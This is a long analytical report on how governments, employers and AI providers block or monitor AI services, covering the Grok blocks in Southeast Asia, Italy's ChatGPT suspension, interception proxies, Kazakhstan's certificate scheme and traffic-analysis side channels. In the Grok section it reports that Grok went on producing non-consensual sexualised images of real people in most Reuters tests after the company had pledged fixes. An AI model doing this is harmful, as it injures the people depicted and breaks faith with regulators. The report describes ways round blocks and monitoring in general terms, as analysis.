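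The Chinese authorities have also faced the identification problem. Their filter could block individual Wikipedia articles until Wikipedia encrypted all its traffic in 2015. The authorities then blocked the whole Chinese-language edition, and in 2019 they extended the block to every language. In 2020 the filter began dropping connections that used an early draft of ECH, four years before Russia did something similar. In both cases China blocked lawful material in order to keep out what it had banned.

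China could filter encrypted traffic with less political backlash than Spain or Russia because Chinese companies offer their own search engines, social networks, video sites, encyclopedias and now chatbots. Someone who can't reach a foreign service usually has a local one, and many people may rarely want the foreign version. When Russia blocked Amazon's and Google's clouds, by contrast, it broke services that its own universities and media relied on.

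State-owned carriers run China's connections to the outside world, so the authorities don't have to persuade dozens of private providers to install and maintain filters. They also require websites hosted in the mainland to register, and a foreign delivery network that wants machines there needs a licensed Chinese partner. As a result, the government can usually order a company that hosts thousands of sites on shared addresses to remove a single site. France gets a similar result from Cloudflare through its courts, but only for sites a judge has named.

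Domestic platforms do most of the censorship that network filtering does not. Chinese law makes them responsible for what their users post, and they delete banned material themselves or risk fines or closure. They must also verify their users' identities, normally through a phone number registered with an identity document. Chinese AI companies have similar duties and generally must file their chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. App stores remove apps that the government forbids, as Apple did with many VPN apps in its Chinese store in 2017.

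On this view, the filter only has to make foreign services inconvenient enough that most people stay on domestic ones, where licensing and company censors take over. It doesn't need to read encrypted conversations on Chinese platforms, because the platforms can already read them. Most of the system's control over what people say therefore comes from the ends of the connection. The engineers thought control belonged there too, although they hoped it would serve the users.

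The cost of China's internet filtering is hard to total because the government publishes no budget for it. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert et al., 2025) describes three drawbacks that apply to censors in general. A censor blocks some things by mistake and misses others. It needs equipment and staff, and because it can't examine everything closely, it often gives all traffic a quick check and studies only the suspicious part. It also loses reputation and trust. In China, scientists lose convenient access to foreign search tools, and international companies have to arrange approved private links to their own offices abroad.

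A democracy could buy the filtering equipment, but it would also need to license websites, make platforms identify their users and have domestic substitutes ready for whatever it blocked, which would be much harder. Russia has been moving in this direction, and its advice to leave Cloudflare for a Russian company makes most sense as part of that effort. Spain and Italy block sites without licensing them, which helps explain why Cloudflare has challenged both systems in court.

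## Whether blocking an AI service reduces its use

China's filter keeps most people off foreign services, but the authorities have had decades to build it, and people there have domestic services to use instead. Elsewhere, governments that block an AI service usually do so suddenly and for a few weeks, and rarely measure what people do next. In the best-known case, Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. By 1 February all three governments had lifted their blocks or begun to lift them.

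### Grok in Southeast Asia

The Malaysian block worked for at least one user. On the day it began, an AFP reporter in Kuala Lumpur sent Grok several prompts and got no response, according to The Edition's *Malaysia suspends access to Musk's Grok AI*. A day later, TRP found that Grok still answered inside X. The two reports are consistent if the AFP reporter was using Grok's own app or website.

The gap in Malaysia's restriction on Grok was partly deliberate. Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil told reporters on 13 January that it covered only Grok and not the whole of X, Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026) reported. This avoided overblocking but left Grok available on X, where its harm was most visible. People were making many of the offending images there by tagging Grok in posts.

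None of the three governments appears to have published figures on how many people kept using Grok. X could probably work this out from its records of which accounts used Grok from Malaysia before the block and whether they continued afterwards.

The terms on which the blocks ended are better documented:

| Country | Block began | End of the block | What the company offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 16 January | Announced on 21 January | To disable image manipulation and keep pornography off the platform |
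| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Confirmation that the required security measures were in place |
| Indonesia | 10 January | Conditional, from 1 February | A letter promising stronger safeguards, limits on some features and tighter enforcement |

Supporters of blocking argue that the threat alone can make a company change its product. In this case, the first concession came before any block. On 9 January xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), although anyone could still make pictures for free in the separate Grok app. Malaysia's regulator had sent formal notices on 3 and 8 January, but X was also facing condemnation in many other countries.

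On 14 January, four days after Indonesia's block, X tightened its restrictions further, saying that the Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing and that it would stop users generating such images where they were illegal, as Kapoor reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). Ofcom had opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general had announced his own earlier on 14 January, so the blocks were only part of the pressure on X.

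The Philippines is a clearer test because it blocked Grok two days after X had announced those changes. The company then contacted the government and promised further changes. The Star's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) quotes the country's cybercrime agency as saying that the platform "will no longer use any content manipulation". Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) adds that xAI pledged to exclude all pornographic material. A promise that broad, made to one government within five days of its block, is hard to attribute to investigations in Britain or California.

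It is less clear that the company kept its promises. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters in the US and UK sent Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, after the Philippines and Malaysia had agreed to restore access. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly the same prompts, so refusing was technically possible.

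These tests don't prove that X misled the Asian governments. The reporters were in other countries, and X may have applied stricter limits in Manila or Kuala Lumpur. The reporters also didn't ask for full nudity, whereas the Malaysian minister had told Parliament, according to The Vibes, that Grok could no longer produce "sexually explicit or obscene images". But the tests rule out a worldwide change as broad as the Philippine pledge.

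The governments lifted their blocks largely on the basis of assurances from X. Malaysia's regulator considered what Bernama called "initial confirmation" from X and said it would keep monitoring. Indonesia's ministry said it would ban Grok again if it found violations, and described X's letter as "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

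The bargaining argument therefore held to a limited extent. The blocks got each government a meeting or a written commitment, even though Malaysians could still use Grok inside X throughout. The blocks don't seem to have needed to stop every user, perhaps because X cared more about being publicly banned, or about a later block on X itself, than about losing a few weeks of chatbot traffic. There is little sign that they changed Grok for anyone else. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In November two US attorneys general sued Musk's businesses, arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when designing and launching the chatbot (The Star, *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026).

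### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's four-week suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 has produced more data than the Grok blocks, but it was a geographic restriction rather than a network block, meaning that the provider itself refused to serve users in the country. The data protection authority, the Garante, cited privacy concerns and ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then refused visitors from Italian addresses. Encryption made no difference because Italian internet providers did not have to identify anyone's traffic. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after responding to the Garante's concerns.

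Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), economists at Monash University, used the suspension as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They followed more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and compared Italians with Austrians and French people before and after the ban, a method called difference-in-differences. If the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any difference in how they changed is the effect of the ban.

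One study found that Italian programmers became about half as likely to publish a finished version of a program in the first two working days after the ban, and then recovered. The data don't show that the ban halved programmers' output, because publishing a release is rare (about 2.4% of programmers did so on a given day), the fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their work showed no significant change.

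*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first paper and reached a different result. It covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on how much Italians produced. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days after the ban. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's code in 2023 contained mistakes that beginners were slow to notice.

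Whatever its direction, that effect is evidence that some programmers in Italy lost access for a few days, because the ban should have changed nothing if everyone had found a way round it at once. But they didn't lose AI help altogether, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working.

The first paper also looked for signs of evasion. It combined data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on a 100-point scale, and they fell back over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' addresses, rose by roughly a tenth over the week. Ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

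Kreitmeir and Raschky think searches fell back because people had found what they were looking for. But people who gave up would also have stopped searching, and a search doesn't show that someone subscribed. The search scale also doesn't measure how many people searched, so a large jump may represent a small share of the population.

Evasion also makes the results of such studies harder to interpret. *Beyond Code* (2025), which used the Italian ban to study software development, points out that the banned group includes people who still have access, which dilutes the measured effect. Suppose losing ChatGPT cuts a programmer's output by 10%, and 30% of Italian programmers get round the ban. The average fall would be only 7%. A small measured effect could therefore mean either that ChatGPT mattered little or that many people got round the ban.

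### Scientists without legal access

The most direct evidence on use comes from scientific writing. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and early users needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, found that by August 2023 scientists in the excluded countries were using ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere, which suggests that the restrictions didn't work.

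Bao and colleagues couldn't see anyone's ChatGPT account, so they looked for signs of its use in scientists' writing. Early versions overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took thousands of abstracts posted before ChatGPT existed, asked ChatGPT to polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. They then ran it on about 340,000 preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal has reviewed them.

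The classifier estimated that scientists had used ChatGPT on 12.6% of abstracts by August 2023. The estimate was 22.29% for China and 11.07% for countries with legal access. The gap opened before the general public in China could use Ernie Bot, the first major chatbot legal there.

Biomedical preprints from countries without access to ChatGPT were 7.9 percentage points more likely to show signs of its use than those from countries with access, over the whole period after its launch and after adjusting for subject and month. In a second collection, mostly computing, physics and mathematics, the gap was 2.2 points. In the first ten weeks, before Google and others had announced competitors, there was no significant difference in either collection. The estimate for the second collection was slightly lower in restricted countries then, which may mean the restrictions slowed people down at first,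 but it could also be chance.

The classifier probably doesn't make enough errors to explain the Chinese figure. On abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, where nearly every positive must be a mistake, it flagged between 2% and 4.5%, and it was no more likely to flag those from restricted countries. The figure could still overstate how often people in China bypass the block, because a Chinese laboratory might send its drafts to an editing company abroad that uses ChatGPT.

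Demand is a harder problem because scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help with English. Use in China might have been even higher without the restrictions. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Restricted countries again had higher use over the whole period, by 2.2 points.

This comparison helps, but more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so it mostly compares China with a few neighbours such as South Korea. Those countries share a need for English, but they may differ in how strongly universities reward publication or how quickly scientists take up new software. Nobody can observe how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if it had been legal. The study is good evidence that the restrictions failed to keep use low, but weaker evidence that they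 had no effect.

The study also tested several restrictions at once. OpenAI refused Chinese users, and the Chinese authorities separately restricted the service. Getting past both took some effort or money, but an industry soon grew up to sell accounts and foreign phone numbers, or to pass users' requests on to ChatGPT. Scientists had a strong professional reason to pay for this. Bao and colleagues accept that scientists may be more motivated or better at finding workarounds than other workers.

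The study would be difficult to repeat today. Its method depends on the characteristic wording of one 2023 model, and Chinese scientists can now choose from several capable domestic chatbots, so an AI-polished abstract from China no longer suggests that its author got past a restriction.

### DeepSeek and the app stores

In 2025 other countries acted against a Chinese chatbot, DeepSeek. Its app reached the top of Apple's download charts that January, and privacy regulators objected that it was sending users' data to China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, and the next day Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

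South Korea's privacy regulator chose a narrower measure, under which DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country from 15 February while it worked on complying with Korean law. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website stayed open, so the regulator advised users not to enter personal information. Downloads resumed in late April after the company had revised its privacy policy.

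Removing an app from app stores mainly affects people who haven't yet installed it. They are likely to be the least committed users, and some may never think of trying the website. A network block can also cut off people who have used the service for months. Several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers.

DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so companies elsewhere could run the same model on their own servers. Blocking DeepSeek's app and website does not affect those copies. That may be acceptable to a privacy regulator, because users' questions then go to the other company instead of to China, but the block would fail if a government's objection was to the model's answers.

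### VPNs after Britain's age checks

The largest recent shift in VPN use followed a UK rule unrelated to AI. On 25 July 2025 Ofcom began to require websites that carry pornography to check UK visitors' ages. Within days VPN apps topped Apple's British download chart, and Proton VPN reported that hourly sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%.

Percentages of that kind mostly reflect a small starting figure, so Ofcom's estimates of user numbers are more useful. Daily users of VPN apps rose from roughly 650,000 before the rule to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Ofcom has also estimated that about 14 million British adults watch pornography online. Even if all the extra VPN users at the peak were among them, only about 5% of that audience would have been using a VPN because of the rule on a given day, though the share who sometimes did so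 must be higher.

Instead of using a VPN, most people went through the age check or, presumably, gave up or moved to sites that ignored the rule. Pornhub's owner said in October 2025 that its British visits had fallen by 77%. That figure overstates the drop, since British visitors using a VPN are counted as foreign, but the VPN figures are too small to explain most of the drop.

British visitors to a blocked chatbot might behave differently from visitors to pornography sites. Someone too embarrassed to upload a passport to a pornography site has a reason to use a VPN, but also has many rival sites to choose from. Someone who depends on a chatbot for work has a stronger reason to keep using the same one, because it may hold months of their conversations.

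People can also get round a rule without a VPN. Since 1 June 2026, Malaysia has barred children under 16 from the largest social media platforms, which were supposed to enforce the rule themselves. Ten weeks later, The Straits Times' *Malaysia was confident in its social media ban* (2026) found children still logged in, including two pre-teen brothers whose mother said they had given false ages to join TikTok.

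### Less use and less harm

Separating casual users from determined ones makes these cases easier to reconcile. Chinese scientists who needed better English found a way to use ChatGPT, while most British visitors to pornography sites did not bother with a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an experiment in which Chen and Yang gave Chinese internet users free tools to get past the country's filter. Access alone did not make them want more uncensored news, but access combined with encouragement to use it did. If most people never much wanted what a block hides, it may last longer than its technical quality would suggest.

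Blocking a popular service can push its users towards evasion tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study by Hobbs and Roberts that found this effect when China suddenly blocked Instagram. People who learn to use a VPN for one service can then use it to reach other blocked sites. Blocking a chatbot that millions of people use every day may therefore weaken a regulator's blocks on illegal sites that few people had sought out before.

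Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs on their devices. An office worker who would evade a block at home may be unable to do so on a managed laptop, so a national block could reduce professional use more than private use. That would poorly serve a rule against fake nudes, since people are unlikely to make many of them at work.

Regulators usually want to reduce some harm, and use is only a rough guide to it. In an invented example, the government blocks an image generator with a million users, 20,000 of whom make fake nudes of people they know. If 15% of the ordinary users and 60% of the abusers get around the block, 159,000 people still use the generator, an 84% fall. But 12,000 of them are abusers, and if they are as active as before, the harm falls by only 40%. The two percentages would be closer if most abusers were impulsive teenagers, who may be no more persistent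 than other users.

Harm can also fall without much change in use. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised pictures on X in the earlier numbers, although the chatbot still made them for the reporters in private. Pictures that strangers can see and repost probably do more damage than pictures that stay on one person's phone, so this change, which X made to its own service, was an improvement for the women concerned. The improvement was incomplete, however. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported a think tank's finding that an overwhelming majority of the Grok content it analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity.

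Malaysia's block on Grok limited what people in Malaysia could make with it, but no national block could have protected Malaysian women from users in other countries. A man abroad could still use Grok to digitally undress a Malaysian woman in a photo and post the result on X, where people in Malaysia could see it because the government had left X open.

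## Whether an operator can learn what is said to an AI service

Malaysia's block on Grok stopped harmless requests along with unlawful ones. An operator that could tell them apart might let the harmless ones through. It could decrypt the traffic with an interception proxy, or infer the subject of a conversation from the size and timing of the encrypted traffic. Employers already decrypt traffic on computers they manage, but when Kazakhstan tried to decrypt its citizens' traffic, the makers of the main browsers refused to allow it. An operator can use inference without anyone's permission, and it worked well in some laboratory tests, but on many services it would raise far more false alarms than true ones.

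### How an interception proxy works

A browser accepts a website's certificate only if its signature traces back to an authority on a list stored in the browser or device. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which authorities start on the list, but whoever administers the device can add others. An employer that wants to read its staff's web traffic creates its own authority and adds it to every work laptop.

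When an employee then opens a chatbot, the proxy answers in its place with a certificate that has the chatbot's name and is signed by the employer's authority. The browser accepts the certificate. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real chatbot, forwards the question and returns the answer, and it can read both in plain text. According to Durumeric, Ma and colleagues in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, people are unlikely to notice unless they examine the certificate by hand.

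The same proxy would fail in the café. A customer's laptop doesn't trust the café's certificate authority, so the browser would show a warning in place of the chatbot. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that administrators have to install a trusted certificate on client devices to prevent this warning. Some apps, unlike browsers, accept only certificates that their developer has chosen, so an employer can block those apps but can't read their traffic with a proxy.

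Companies were buying this equipment long before chatbots, mostly to filter content and catch malware. By March 2015 nearly 60 manufacturers advertised it, according to a count that Durumeric and colleagues cite. A prompt is text leaving the company's network, so an employer can have the proxy store it, search it for card numbers or client names, and block the request if it contains any. The proxy can also let staff ask a chatbot questions but prevent them from uploading files, which a filter that works from site names can't do.

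A proxy can usually also read a request that a laptop sends to an AI feature inside other software. But the request may contain only an instruction and a pointer to a document that the software company already stores, and the proxy can't read what that company then sends to the model.

Monitoring software installed on the laptop would give the employer the same text, but neither method covers an employee who types the question into their own phone.

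### What interception does to security

In 2017 Durumeric and colleagues published an analysis of nearly eight billion connections, recorded over one week at three large internet services. They could recognise interception because a proxy usually opens a connection differently from the browser behind it. They found at least ten times as much of it as earlier studies had, and it often left people less secure:

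| Service | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare (US connections for the interception rate) | 10.9% | 54% |

Antivirus programs on people's own computers caused some of this, so these are not counts of workplace proxies. But among connections through network equipment, interception made 62% less secure, and 58% had faults severe enough for an attacker to intercept them later. Interception slightly improved security for some people with very old browsers.

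The researchers also tested 12 corporate products. With default settings, 11 exposed connections to known attacks, and five introduced severe faults, such as failing to check a website's certificate properly. That fault is especially serious because the browser can't make up for it. CISA explains that a device behind one of these products can verify only its connection to the product, and has to rely on the product to check the real website. The padlock in an employee's browser therefore doesn't show whether the connection between the product and the website is secure.

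These tests date from early 2016, and several of the researchers worked for Mozilla, Google or Cloudflare, which have their own reasons to dislike interception. The products have presumably improved. TLS 1.3 removed many of the weak encryption methods behind the worst results, so a proxy that uses it on both sides can't repeat those mistakes. Even with TLS 1.3, though, users depend on the proxy to check certificates, because that is part of how interception works. A proxy that logs prompts also collects in one place what people may have told a chatbot and nobody else.

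### The American guide to inspecting TLS 1.3

Companies in finance and health care have a related problem on their own servers. They must follow best practices for monitoring incoming data for attacks, and TLS 1.3 complicates this, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Under older versions of TLS, a company could often decrypt what people sent to a server by giving its monitoring equipment a copy of the server's long-term key. TLS 1.3 sets up fresh keys that can't be worked out from the long-term key, so some companies have had trouble moving to it.

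NIST responded with a practice guide, SP 1800-37, which it finished in September 2025. The guide, Newhouse's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (2025), covers only traffic to application servers inside data centres that the company itself controls, according to NIST's announcement, *Now Available*. A company can recover its view of that traffic because it owns one end of the connection.

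A hospital that ran an AI model on its own servers could therefore use the guide to inspect the questions that reached the model. The guide wouldn't help the hospital see what its doctors type into an outside chatbot, because the AI company controls the other end of that connection. For that, the hospital would have to manage the doctors' laptops. The guide wouldn't help an internet provider, which controls neither end.

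### Sweden's Government Offices

An employer that owns its staff's laptops can also block AI services instead of reading what staff send to them. Sweden's Government Offices, which comprise the prime minister's office and the ministries, blocked staff from using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude from 26 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). Ekot, the news programme of the Swedish public broadcaster Sveriges Radio, had reported the plan three days earlier, citing internal information, according to Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026).

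InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп'ютерах* (2026) relays reports by the public broadcasters Sveriges Radio and SVT. The head of digitalisation at the Government Offices said that using AI services whose developers have no formal agreement with the office could harm information security. The office had already blocked DeepSeek. It still allows Microsoft's Copilot, after an internal review that led it to tighten Copilot's protections, though it won't disclose how. Some staff can still use ChatGPT and Claude through Intric, an internal platform.

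None of these reports explains whether the block is on the computers or on the office network, but it makes little difference because the office controls both. The platform matters more because staff who use it send their questions to a system run for the office, where the office can keep records or set limits without intercepting anyone's connection to an outside company. The questions presumably still reach OpenAI and Anthropic, but under terms the office has accepted.

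Sweden's tax agency and National Board of Institutional Care have also blocked such tools, and its debt enforcement agency is considering it. These blocks should be fairly effective on the computers they cover. But a civil servant can still describe a confidential document to a chatbot on a personal phone, and the Government Offices would have no technical means of finding out. Approved alternatives probably do more to prevent that than the block does, because people with a decent tool at work have less reason to use their phones.

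### Kazakhstan's certificate

A government that wanted to read its citizens' conversations with chatbots could ask them to trust its own certificate authority, as an employer does on work laptops. Kazakhstan has twice tried this for web traffic in general. In July 2019, internet providers there told customers to install a government-issued certificate. The EFF, a US digital rights group, reported that Censored Planet, a project that measures internet censorship, found the interception stopped after the first week of August. The government called the scheme a successful pilot against foreign security threats and said it might use the scheme again.

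Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject the certificate later that August. The interception had already ended, but the change made the certificate useless for another attempt.

The second attempt came in December 2020, in the capital, then called Nur-Sultan. Internet providers had to block foreign sites, including Google and Twitter, for anyone who had not installed a new certificate, according to MacRumors' *Apple and Other Browser Makers Ban Kazakhstan HTTPS Certificate* (2020). This time Microsoft joined the other three in refusing it. Erwin and Wilson (2020) wrote in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan*, a post on Mozilla's blog, that Firefox would reject the certificate "even if the user has installed it", and they urged people to remove it and change their passwords.

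The refusal protected what people wrote, but it didn't restore access to the blocked sites. Providers still blocked people without the certificate, and people who had installed it now got an error message. Erwin and Wilson suggested that they look into VPNs or the Tor Browser. Kazakhstan could have kept blocking the sites for as long as it could tolerate losing them, as China does, but it couldn't let people use them while it read their traffic.

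Browser makers treat employers differently. When Durumeric and colleagues were writing, Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the safety check that ties a website to particular keys if an administrator had installed the certificate. Mozilla acknowledged in its post that Kazakhs who installed the certificate were "choosing to trust" it, but overruled them. Their choice was not entirely free, because internet providers had made the certificate a condition of using much of the internet.

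This protection depends on a few American organisations that make most of the world's browsers, and on them finding out which certificate a government is using. A state whose people mostly used a domestic browser wouldn't need those organisations' agreement. A state could also require monitoring software on new phones, but it would then have to confront the phone makers.

### Inferring a topic from closed traffic

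An operator that can't decrypt the traffic can sometimes still infer some of what an AI service sends. Chatbots usually send an answer a little at a time so that people can start reading at once. Encryption doesn't hide the size and timing of these pieces, which depend partly on what the model is writing. In 2024 Weiss and others used these patterns to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding AI agents that staff run without approval.

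In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one chosen topic from everything else people ask, which is closer to what a censor might want. Their topic was whether money laundering is legal. They used a language model to write 100 versions of that question, mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and sent them all to 28 models served by 11 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

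Recall and precision measure how well this works. Recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the observer catches, and precision is the share of the observer's alarms that are correct. Flagging more conversations usually raises recall but lowers precision, and flagging fewer does the reverse.

Precision also depends on how common the topic is. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case in which one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic. Projected precision was 100% at recall of up to 20% for 17 of the 28 models, and remained 100% at 50% recall for eight of those 17. For the eight most resistant models, it was below 3% at 5% recall.

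### Alarms per million conversations

A million conversations at this rate would include 100 about the topic. The counts below are calculated from McDonald and Bar Or's published precision figures, which are rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, so the larger counts are rough.

| Service tested | False alarms when catching 20 of the 100 | False alarms when catching 50 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
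| GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | None projected | None projected |
| GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI | None projected | About 430 |
| DeepSeek V3 from DeepSeek | None projected | About 1,700 |
| GPT-4o mini from Microsoft | About 1,300 | About 12,000 |
| Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic | About 1,600 | About 17,000 |
| Nova Lite from Amazon | About 20,000 | 100,000 or more |

GPT-4o mini had very different results at OpenAI and Microsoft. Both companies served the same model, so the difference probably comes from how each one sent out the answers.

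The "none projected" finding is weaker than it looks. McDonald and Bar Or had at most 11,716 unrelated questions to test for false alarms, and probably used about 2,340 of them, a fifth, for each test. One false alarm among 2,340 would give exactly the 10.5% precision they report for four models at 50% recall, which supports that estimate. An observer who made no mistakes on 2,340 questions could still have a true rate as high as 1,300 false alarms per million, because an observer with that rate would pass such a test without a mistake about one time in 20. Among a million unrelated conversations, an observer with that rate who caught 20 real ones would also flag 1,300 others. Even a clean test on all 11,716 questions couldn't rule out a rate of about 260 per million. McDonald and Bar Or warn that their projections extrapolate from a small test and should be read conservatively.

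They also think a real observer might do better than they did, for example by collecting more data. In a larger experiment on one model, accuracy kept rising as they added more data. But real traffic is messier than theirs, and they tested single questions rather than conversations that change topic.

An observer who follows one person for a long time has an easier task. Suppose someone has 1,000 conversations a year with a service where the observer catches half of the target conversations and raises 430 false alarms per million. If they never mention the topic, they have about a one in three chance of triggering at least one false alarm that year. If they ask about it ten times, they would trigger about five alarms on average. A security service could find this useful for identifying people who keep returning to a forbidden subject. The calculation treats mistakes as random, though, and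 someone who often asks innocent questions about banking law would probably trigger more false alarms than it predicts.

A regulator that wants to enforce a rule about what people ask gets much less from it. Even a correct alarm reveals only that someone asked about money laundering, and that person might be a criminal, a student or a bank's compliance officer. The alarm relies on the pattern of the answer, so the person may have read most of the answer before the alarm comes. The experiment also used only text, so it doesn't show whether an observer could tell an unlawful picture from a lawful one, as Malaysia would have needed to do.

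### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until that November. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had all made changes. Some other companies declined, and several never replied. Microsoft announced the work in a blog post, *Whisper Leak* (2025). The researchers collected all their results before the fixes, so the table above describes the services as they were then. Most of those companies have since released newer models.

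OpenAI and Microsoft add random filler to each piece of an answer, as Cloudflare had already done after the 2024 study. Providers can also send the words in larger groups or mix in dummy data, which typically doubles or triples the traffic. In the tests McDonald and Bar Or use to sum up the three defences, each lowered a score combining precision and recall by 3.5 to 4.8 points out of 100, and none stopped the inference altogether.

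Filler lowered the score for Microsoft's GPT-4o mini service from 97.5 to 92.9, which may be enough to make this kind of monitoring impractical. The same service scored 93.4 in the main experiment, and at that level an observer trying to catch 20 of the 100 conversations would also have got about 1,300 false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or judge that filler probably removes the practical risk for now, but that better methods could bring it back.

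An operator that built a system on this kind of inference would therefore depend on AI companies not changing how they send answers. Companies can make that change without anyone's permission, and since November 2025 they have had a public reason to do so.

### Later studies

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether an observer could infer what kind of request a user had made. They sent 60 prompts, 100 times each, to ten open-weight models, and the observer had to sort the resulting 60,000 exchanges into six kinds of request, such as writing code, summarising or solving a maths problem. The observer was right 76.7% of the time on average, compared with about 17% for guessing. Identifying which of the ten models had answered was easier, with 97.7% accuracy.

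Of the six kinds of conversation, a regulator might care most about adversarial requests. Suppose one conversation in 100 is of this kind and the observer's mistakes are spread evenly over the five wrong kinds. In a million conversations, the observer would correctly flag about 7,700 as adversarial and wrongly flag about 46,000, so about six in seven flags would be false.

The test was also easier than a real network would be. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, so the answers didn't pass through any commercial provider's defences. The observer knew in advance that every exchange belonged to one of the six kinds, and where each exchange began and ended. With only 60 prompts, the observer may partly have learned to recognise those prompts rather than their kinds. Rewording the prompts made the models harder to identify, but not impossible.

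AI agents may give away more, because they call a model many times to finish one job. Pouryousef and colleagues had small teams of agents work on ten kinds of task, including fixing software and analysing contracts, and an observer could identify the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. Traffic from a single agent was often enough to do this. All the agents ran on the same small model, so the researchers could be sure that the differences in traffic came from the tasks.

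Neither McDonald and Bar Or nor Pouryousef and colleagues tested whether an observer could find AI conversations among other internet traffic. An operator would have to do that first, normally by using the site's name or address, which ECH and shared hosting can hide.

*Detecting Shadow AI* gives employers good reasons not to rely on inference from traffic. The method needs equipment on the network path and separate training for each agent and provider. It produces a probability and can't tie the traffic to a particular program or user. It also comes "uncomfortably close" to the content of conversations, which, according to the paper, a governance tool should leave alone. An employer that owns the work computer can use its records to see which program opened a connection, so it has little need to infer this from traffic.

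### Permission and ownership

Whether an operator can read what people say to an AI service depends on whether it owns the device or has its user's consent. An office router and a café router sit at the same point on the way to a chatbot, but only the office can read the conversation, because it set up the laptop. Kazakhstan's internet providers carried their customers' traffic and had government backing, yet they still needed each customer to install a certificate. An operator's position in the network lets it block the conversation or guess its subject.

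Consent can be hard to judge, however. A Kazakh who refused the certificate lost access to Google, and an employee who refuses monitoring may lose a job. Browser makers overrode the Kazakh scheme but still let employers install certificates, seemingly in large part because employers own the laptops. Ownership is a less useful guide when a college asks students to install its certificate on their own laptops before they can use the campus Wi-Fi. These students have agreed, under some pressure, to let the college read what passes through its proxy, including questions to a chatbot. The browser will normally accept the certificate, because its maker can't tell how freely the student agreed.

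## Whether AI providers can enforce rules without the network

An AI provider can read a conversation without installing a certificate on the user's laptop, because its model needs the question in readable form to answer it. This let the US and Chinese governments make companies withdraw models, filter answers and close one kind of app in 2026 without asking internet providers to inspect any traffic. But AI providers often don't know who their users are or where they live, and resellers profit from that. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, no provider can refuse their requests.

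### What a provider can do with a conversation

An AI provider can refuse individual requests. Because requests come through an account, it can also compare a customer's requests over time. It can require proof of identity, block customers in certain countries, or withdraw a model from everyone.

Anthropic uses several of these controls on its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation. If a classifier flags a request as seeking help with a cyberattack, it stops the reply. The service then notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

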